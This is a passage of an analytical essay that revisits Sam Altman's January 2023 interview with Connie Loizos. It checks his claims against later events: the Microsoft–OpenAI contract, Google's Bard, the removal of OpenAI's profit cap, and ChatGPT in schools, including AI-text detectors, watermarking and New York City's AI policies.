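OpenAI's need for computing power led Microsoft to loosen the hosting terms. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, but kept its exclusive right to host the API. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that the right of first refusal had also ended and that it had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The announcement said OpenAI could "now" develop some products jointly with third parties, which suggests that the earlier contracts had restricted this. It also said Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI without OpenAI, so the restrictions had applied to both companies.

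A deal between Amazon and OpenAI then strained the remaining terms. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the accompanying cloud deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Microsoft's exclusive licence still stood and that "stateless" API requests, in which the model keeps no memory between requests, would run on Azure even if they arose from OpenAI's work with Amazon.

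This arrangement did not last long. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it could serve all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* explains that OpenAI can therefore grant other companies comparable rights without breaching the contract. Loizos's headline became true in all four senses more than three years after she wrote it, although OpenAI's products usually still reach Azure first.

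The amendment also removed some of the "weirdness" that Altman had praised Microsoft for understanding. The old contract would have ended the exclusivity once OpenAI achieved AGI, a provision that Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls the "AGI clause". OpenAI now pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieves. The new contract is much more ordinary and avoids a dispute between the companies over what counts as AGI.

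### A platform and its own best customer

Altman told the audience that OpenAI saw itself mainly as a platform for other businesses to build on, but that he respected the strategy of "platform plus killer app". He said OpenAI would make some products of its own to show what was possible.

This strategy can hurt the platform's customers. Loizos brought up Jasper, which sold a copywriting tool built on OpenAI's models and now had to compete with the free ChatGPT. Altman advised startups to assume that OpenAI's models would keep improving, and to build close relationships with customers and "deep value" on top of the model. The advice is sensible, but startups that follow it still have to guess which app OpenAI will make next.

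He also confirmed that a video model was coming but declined to say when. OpenAI previewed one, Sora, in February 2024 and released it that December.

### Google and the comment Altman wanted remembered

Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT, but had not released it to the public. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff this was because wrong answers posed a greater "reputational risk" to Google than to a startup. Loizos paraphrased this to Altman as Google saying the technology was too imperfect to release. He replied that he hoped she would hold Google to that comment "when they launch something anyway".

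Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, less than four weeks after the interview. It opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March. One of its first advertisements showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

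Altman was right that Google would launch something anyway, but his charge of inconsistency is only partly fair. Google's managers had said they would move more cautiously than a startup, which is different from promising to wait until chatbots stopped making mistakes. According to CNBC, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the same staff meeting that Google had a lot planned for 2023. Google also called Bard an experiment and began with a small group of testers. The timing is harder to defend, because chatbots can't have become much more reliable between December and February. But Google now had a popular competitor, so its caution seems to have depended partly on nobody else going first.

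The advertisement also showed that Google's original worry had been reasonable, since a wrong answer did hurt it more than it would have hurt a startup. Altman, whose company's release had put Google under pressure, had treated that worry as an excuse.

### Would ChatGPT finish Google?

An audience member asked Altman about predictions that his technology would be the end of Google. He said such predictions are "usually wrong" because people forget that the dominant company can respond, and he described Google's people as "pretty smart, pretty competent". He expected search to change at some point, but less dramatically in the short term than people thought, and guessed that people would keep using Google in the same way "for quite some time".

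The prediction that Google would survive has held up well. Alphabet's reported revenue from search and related advertising rose from $39.5 billion in the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release, to $56.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much people search, since Google can also earn more from each search, but growth of more than 40% in three years would be unusual for a failing business.

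Google also countered with a chatbot, Bard, which it renamed Gemini in 2024. Alphabet said on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a total of 1.2 billion weekly users that September. These numbers are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is missing from most weekly counts, and because OpenAI's figure covers all its products. One can conclude only that OpenAI has at least 1.2 billion monthly users, so it probably still leads the Gemini app, by a margin that neither company has published.

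Altman's guess that people would keep using Google in the same way for "quite some time" held up less well, although the phrase is vague. In May 2024, 16 months after the interview, Google began putting AI-written summaries above its ordinary results for American users, and it soon added advertisements to them. People still type questions into the same box, but they often get an answer instead of a list of pages to visit. OpenAI helped bring about this change, and in October 2024 it added web search to ChatGPT, becoming the direct competitor to Google that Loizos's readers had wondered about.

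### Cheap intelligence and several AGIs

Loizos asked whether Altman worried that competitors would turn OpenAI's product into a commodity. "To some degree I hope it is," he said. He wanted the cost of intelligence to keep falling, and he wanted several AGIs in the world, to allow for different viewpoints and so that nobody would "get too powerful". He added that competition was good, at least until AGI, but did not say what should replace it afterwards.

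The hope for low prices came true. On 1 March 2023, seven weeks after the interview, OpenAI began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models.

But low prices don't prevent concentration of power, because a few companies can sell something cheaply to everyone. The cost of training the strongest models makes concentration more likely. The FTC's staff report quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the figure would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The staff also found that at least one of the companies they studied believed only a few developers could surpass the best existing models. There are several leading developers, as Altman wished, but a new one would find it very hard to join them.

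Altman seems to share this concern. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI…*, and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* both reported in August 2026 that he was worried about a few powerful companies controlling AI. OpenAI is one of the most powerful of these companies. His worry is consistent with what he told Loizos, and it suggests that he doesn't think competition has solved the problem.

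Altman's argument about viewpoints is weaker than his argument about power. Loizos asked how the systems' viewpoints would differ if they all learned from the same data. He replied that society would set broad limits and that users would tell their AI what values to follow within them, perhaps by writing a few pages about what they want. A single company could offer that, so several AGIs would be needed only to keep any one owner from becoming too powerful.

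### The October 2022 email

Altman emailed OpenAI's board about how to discourage some competition fifteen weeks before he praised competition on stage. The email became public in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on his blog.

Altman told the board that OpenAI wanted to create and release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, before "Stability or someone else" did. The startup Stability AI had just become famous for giving away an image generator. Altman wrote that releasing such a model generally discourages others from releasing similarly powerful ones and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

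On the most charitable reading, Altman was proposing to compete by giving away something useful. A free model would have given more people access to AI, which is the future he described to Loizos, and a startup that can't raise money because a better product is free has lost to ordinary competition. He may also have had safety in mind. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so someone who considered OpenAI more careful than its rivals could prefer that the popular free model come from OpenAI. And the plan was for a model as capable as GPT-3, which was two years old and very far from an AGI.

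This reading fits the plan better than it fits the sentence about funding. A company that wants many developers in the long run has no obvious reason to see a benefit in new ones being unable to raise money. The published passage doesn't mention safety either, though Altman may have raised it elsewhere. His colleagues wrote similar things that year. In texts quoted in *Highlights musk v altman openai*, Ilya Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source efforts were not going far enough "to really hurt stability", and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wanted to get the company's technology to as many people as possible, with the long-term aims of "maintaining lead, reducing competition".

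Altman could sincerely want several AGIs in the world and still want OpenAI to be well ahead of the others. But his statement to Loizos is poor evidence of how OpenAI would treat its rivals. The email is better evidence because he wrote it for people who would act on it. OpenAI didn't carry out the plan until almost three years later, in August 2025, when it next released a language model that people could download and run themselves. Many others were already available by then.

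### What became of the profit cap

Altman told Loizos that another reason not to worry about falling prices was that OpenAI had capped how much its investors could earn and so had no incentive to "capture all of the infinite dollars". He later predicted that the cap would "turn out to be super important".

OpenAI announced its capped-profit structure in March 2019, according to the company's timeline of its dispute with Musk. Each investor could receive up to a fixed multiple of its investment, and any profit beyond that went to the nonprofit that controlled the company. FTC staff noted reports that Microsoft's share of the profits was capped at $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested by 2023. The cap would therefore matter only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which Altman thought AGI might bring about.

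OpenAI removed the profit cap in its October 2025 restructuring, before it had limited anyone's returns. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose but can pay its shareholders without limit. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares, valued at roughly $135 billion, which is already more than the reported cap would have let it collect. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion and Microsoft still had the same percentage, its stake would be worth $2.7 trillion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received about a quarter of the shares. It gains if OpenAI does moderately well, because it no longer has to wait until investors reach their limits, but it gives up most of the extreme profits that the cap had reserved for it.

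In a letter to staff in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though a single AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. The competition he had hoped for in 2023 had become his reason for dropping the limit. Competitors do make it harder for any one company to earn unlimited profits. But if competition keeps profits modest, a cap costs investors nothing, and OpenAI would not have needed to remove it to raise money on more conventional terms. Investors cared about the cap because they thought their returns might exceed it, which is the situation it was designed for.

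## ChatGPT in schools

On 3 January 2023, nine days before the interview, New York City's education department confirmed that it had blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. A spokesperson cited "negative impacts on student learning" and worries about safety and accuracy, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. GovTech reported that the department had acted in December, after schools asked it to.

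The block was narrower than most headlines implied. Students could still open ChatGPT on a phone or at home, and a school that wanted to study the technology could apply for access. Business Insider's *CEO of ChatGPT maker responds to schools' plagiarism concerns* (2023) described New York and Seattle as banning students and teachers from using it. Loizos was more careful, telling Altman that the story was probably not as big as it had seemed. She asked what he would tell worried educators and mentioned that her 15-year-old son had used ChatGPT to understand some science, then wondered whether it could write his papers.

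Altman replied that tools for detecting AI text might help for a while, but that schools should not rely on them. He said schools would adapt to ChatGPT as they had adapted to calculators, and that it was such a good personal tutor that people "won't want to go back".

### Can teachers detect it?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a model wrote a passage. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes the one OpenAI released on 31 January 2023, 19 days after the interview. OpenAI staff collected texts by people, split each into a prompt and a response, and had various models answer the same prompts. They then trained a language model to tell the human responses from the machine ones. The detector gives each text a score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be before the program labels the text as AI-written. Raising that threshold reduces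 false accusations but lets more cheating go undetected. Because the detector uses only the wording, a student can evade it by rewriting the passage.

The detector flagged 26% of the AI-written passages and 9% of the human-written ones in OpenAI's test set of English texts. At those rates, if a school checked 1,000 honest essays and 200 written by ChatGPT, the detector would flag 90 of the honest essays and 52 of ChatGPT's, so nearly two thirds of the students flagged would be innocent. OpenAI called the test set challenging, so the detector might have done better on ordinary essays, and the company warned against using it as the main basis for a decision. Loizos had asked Altman whether such tools could become irrelevant within a few months, and he had answered, "I suspect." OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July because of its low accuracy.

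Detectors were also more likely to wrongly flag non-native English writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share wrongly flagged dropped to about 12%.

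Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that better models would make detection even harder. Their argument relies on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, which is 0 if the two have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. A detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.2 and a school tolerates 1% false alarms, even the best possible detector catches at most 21% of AI essays. The area under the ROC curve, which measures a detector's performance across all thresholds and is 0.5 for guessing, can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, or 0.68 in this example.

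The mathematics is right, but the distance between human and chatbot writing could be large for real essays. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues pointed out the same year that small differences add up over a longer text, so a detector can still do well with enough text. Companies also don't have to make their chatbots write like a 15-year-old.

Recent tests favour this more hopeful view. Altman was right about the detectors of 2023 but too pessimistic about the best later ones. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested commercial detectors on about 2,000 human passages and AI-written counterparts. The best detector, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing or missed AI writing in medium and long passages. It also held up against a "humaniser", a program that rewrites AI text to escape detection. Other detectors are easier to fool. In a test of four described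 in *A flag is not a verdict*, three produced no false alarms, but on humanised text one tool's detection rate fell to 22.5% and another's to 2.5%.

Altman's point that "a determined person" would get around any detector may not apply to most students who cheat. A teacher of 15 years, commenting under Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), wrote that the vast majority of cheats don't cover their tracks. The teacher compared detection to a speed limit, which reduces dangerous driving without stopping everyone who wants to speed.

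### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer puts into a model's text so that software can recognise it later. United Nations University describes a common method, which Anthropic may use for Claude, though the company has not published its method. At each step, the model has many possible next words, and several are about equally good. A secret key selects part of the vocabulary as a "green list", and the model chooses words on that list slightly more often. In many versions, the list also depends on the previous word, so it changes from word to word. Readers do not notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

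In a 200-word passage where half the vocabulary is green at each step, a human writer will use about 100 green words by chance, and 117 or more less than 1% of the time, so 117 is a reasonable threshold. If the model's bias toward green words raises their share to 62%, its passages average 124 green words and usually reach the threshold. A word still counts as evidence after editing only if both it and the word before it are unchanged. If a student changes one word in four, that is true of about 56% of words (0.75 × 0.75), so the average drops to 113 or 114 and most passages fall below the threshold.

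OpenAI's real figures are similar. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI detects its watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but in only 17% once someone has changed a quarter of the words. This is roughly what Altman meant when he told Loizos that people would "figure out how much of the text they have to change".

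The 17% probably refers to the same short passages of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and if so it is less damning than it looks. In the made-up example, a 1,000-word essay with a quarter of its words changed would still average about 567 green words, above the threshold of 537, so the detector would catch nearly all such essays. False alarms also become rarer with length. For one scheme, Li Chen and Kim calculate a chance of less than 0.011% at 100 words. Having another model reword the whole essay is a much better way to cheat, because hardly any of the original word choices survive.

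Altman said OpenAI "will experiment" with watermarks, which understated its progress. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had said publicly in November 2022 that the company had a working prototype. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a watermark had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents described in the report, it was 99.9% effective given enough new text, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how much was enough.

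OpenAI had technical reasons to hesitate over watermarking ChatGPT's text. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) says that the watermark survived paraphrasing, but that users could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting it. The company also worried that a watermark would stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI as a writing aid. There was also a commercial reason, which Altman hadn't mentioned on stage. In an April 2023 survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, and 69% expected detection to lead to false accusations, according to the Journal's figures quoted by Willison (2024).

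European law has since removed part of this commercial problem by requiring every large provider to mark its text. Anthropic began marking Claude's output worldwide after the rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). Ofgang (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, told teachers that Google already marks its text. OpenAI said in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that it would follow, starting with ChatGPT users in the EU, and that researchers would get the detection tool first. A teacher in New York therefore can't yet use the tool on a pupil's essay, which probably carries no OpenAI mark anyway. Students can also still avoid these marks by downloading a model and running it themselves.

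Even a correct hit doesn't prove cheating. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text can carry the mark after Claude has only proofread or translated it. The detector would give the same result for an essay that a student wrote in Spanish and had Claude translate as for one that Claude wrote entirely. Schools can use a hit as a reason to talk to the student, but Altman's advice not to build policy on detection is still sound.

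### The calculator comparison

Altman said that society had adapted to calculators and, he imagined, "changed what we tested for in math classes". He called generated text a more extreme version of the same thing, with more extreme benefits.

Research on calculators in schools is mostly reassuring. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined the results of 54 studies. Pupils who used calculators in both lessons and tests got better at calculation and problem-solving. Those who used them in lessons but not in tests did about as well as pupils who had never used them. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 review of 79 studies found an exception in fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Calculators probably did little harm in later grades because children had already learned to do arithmetic by hand.

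Adaptation to calculators was also slow. Cheap pocket calculators spread in the 1970s, but the SAT, the main American university admission test, did not allow them until 1994. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after it launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5.

The comparison with calculators assumes that schools can separate the routine part of a task from the part worth learning, and hand over only the routine part. This is easy with a calculator, because a pupil working out how long a journey takes must still decide what to divide by what. ChatGPT takes the question as the teacher set it and returns a finished answer, including the decisions. Those decisions are usually the point of an essay. A teacher sets one on *Macbeth* so that the pupil has to find an argument and notice where it fails. In mathematics, pupils with calculators could move on to harder tasks. There is no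 obvious equivalent for essays, because the harder tasks also consist of thinking and writing.

Teachers can still change how they test by having pupils write in class or defend an essay aloud. Adam Stevens, a New York history teacher who told Chalkbeat in 2023 that blocking ChatGPT was counterproductive, suggested having a class critique the chatbot's answer and improve it. He also thought schools had helped create the problem by training pupils to chase points on a marking scheme. These changes to testing are good ideas, but writing in class takes up lesson time, and a teacher with 150 pupils can't hold many oral exams.

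### ChatGPT as a tutor

Altman's evidence for ChatGPT as a tutor was praise from teachers and his own use of it. He said he much preferred learning from it to having to "go read a textbook". But he is an adult learning by choice, and a pupil with homework due tomorrow may just want the answer.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, the teacher went over a topic and the pupils then practised. Some classes had only their books and notes, some had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

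During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group. The hint-giving version removed nearly all of this harm, but its users did no better than the pupils with books. Many pupils had asked the plain chatbot for solutions, which were right only about half the time. They didn't realise they had learned less. Enthusiasm for a chatbot, whether from pupils or from Altman, is therefore weak evidence that it teaches well.

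Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a much better result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They studied 194 students in a Harvard physics course over two weeks. Each student learned one topic in a class built around group problem-solving and the other at home with an AI tutor. The median gain between tests before and after the lesson was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically spent 49 minutes on it instead of the hour in class. The instructors designed the tutor to go one step at a time and gave it correct worked solutions so that it wouldn't invent its own. But the tests came straight after the lessons, so it's unclear how much the students remembered later. Harvard undergraduates are also unusually good at teaching themselves, so the result may not apply to other students.

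A trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, published at the end of 2025, tested an AI tutor in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted for the 165 pupils, and approved 76% of them with little or no editing. Pupils whose tutor used the AI solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils with a human tutor alone. The result is promising, but the trial was small, Google was testing its own model, and a school can't afford to have a person check every message for every child.

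AI help without safeguards has also harmed adults' learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted half averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code.

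The tutor Altman described is possible, but someone has to design it around a teacher's aims, and ChatGPT in January 2023 was a plain chatbot without that design. In July 2025, OpenAI added a "study mode" that asks guiding questions before it gives answers. Students can turn it off, though, and those who need the guidance most will probably do so.

### What schools did

New York dropped its block in May 2023. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, explained the change in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He called the initial caution justified but said that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do, and he promised teachers examples and a toolkit. He described a middle school in Queens where pupils checked the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers and teachers tried using AI to grade papers. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reports that the city announced an AI Policy Lab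 in October.

The promised policy took much longer. GovTech reported that AI use grew after the block ended while citywide rules lagged behind, and that some schools wrote their own. The city published preliminary guidance on 24 March 2026. *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (Gould, 2026) describes it as a traffic light, with red for assigning grades, yellow for research and green for translation. According to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*, officials were still working out whether and how pupils could use AI for homework, which is roughly what Loizos's son had asked more than three years earlier.

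On 2 September 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the city reversed its policy again and banned generative AI for one school year for pupils up to the eighth grade (about age 14). The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High school pupils get two 45-minute lessons about AI, and at most 50,000 of them can join five supervised pilots. One of these, the reading and writing program Quill, is limited to 15 minutes a week. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not grade with it, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, which rules out the use Banks had praised in Queens. In April 2027, an advisory group is due to recommend what comes next.

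Mamdani defended the ban by saying that children "need to learn what it feels like to not know the answer" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). This is also the best objection to the calculator comparison, and the Turkish experiment supports it. The city's choice of pilot tools that leave the thinking to the pupil also fits the evidence. But nobody has shown that a total ban for younger children works better than a well-designed tutor, and the ban, like the 2023 block, can't control what children use on a phone at home.

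Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, reported that on the same day Los Angeles stopped all its pupils from using AI on district devices. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called New York's ban a "knee-jerk reaction", a criticism similar to Banks's of the first ban. Brizard expects richer children to learn to use AI at home while poorer ones fall behind. Some parents thought the policy was too weak because the city's screen-time limits after second grade are only recommendations.

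RAND, an American research organisation, found in 2025 that 54% of students and 53% of English, mathematics and science teachers were using AI for school, up more than 15 percentage points from a year or two before. Fewer than half of school principals said they had any policy or guidance on it. In a later RAND survey, quoted in Briefly's *How are NYC schools using AI*, 67% of students thought that relying on AI for their studies damaged critical thinking, up from 54% some months before.

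Altman predicted that people wouldn't want to go back, but the two largest school districts in the United States have partly gone back, at least for a year. His argument that early release gives society time to adapt has held up somewhat better. Researchers could run the Turkish and Harvard experiments in 2023 only because GPT-4 was already available, and anyone designing a school tutor today knows more because of them. If OpenAI had waited and released a much stronger chatbot first, schools would have been no better prepared. But most of the time to adapt was wasted. Pupils adapted in weeks, while the country's largest school system took more than three years to write preliminary guidance and replaced much of it within six months. OpenAI could have helped by warning schools before it launched ChatGPT in the middle of a school year. It published its first, preliminary advice for educators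 two months after the launch.
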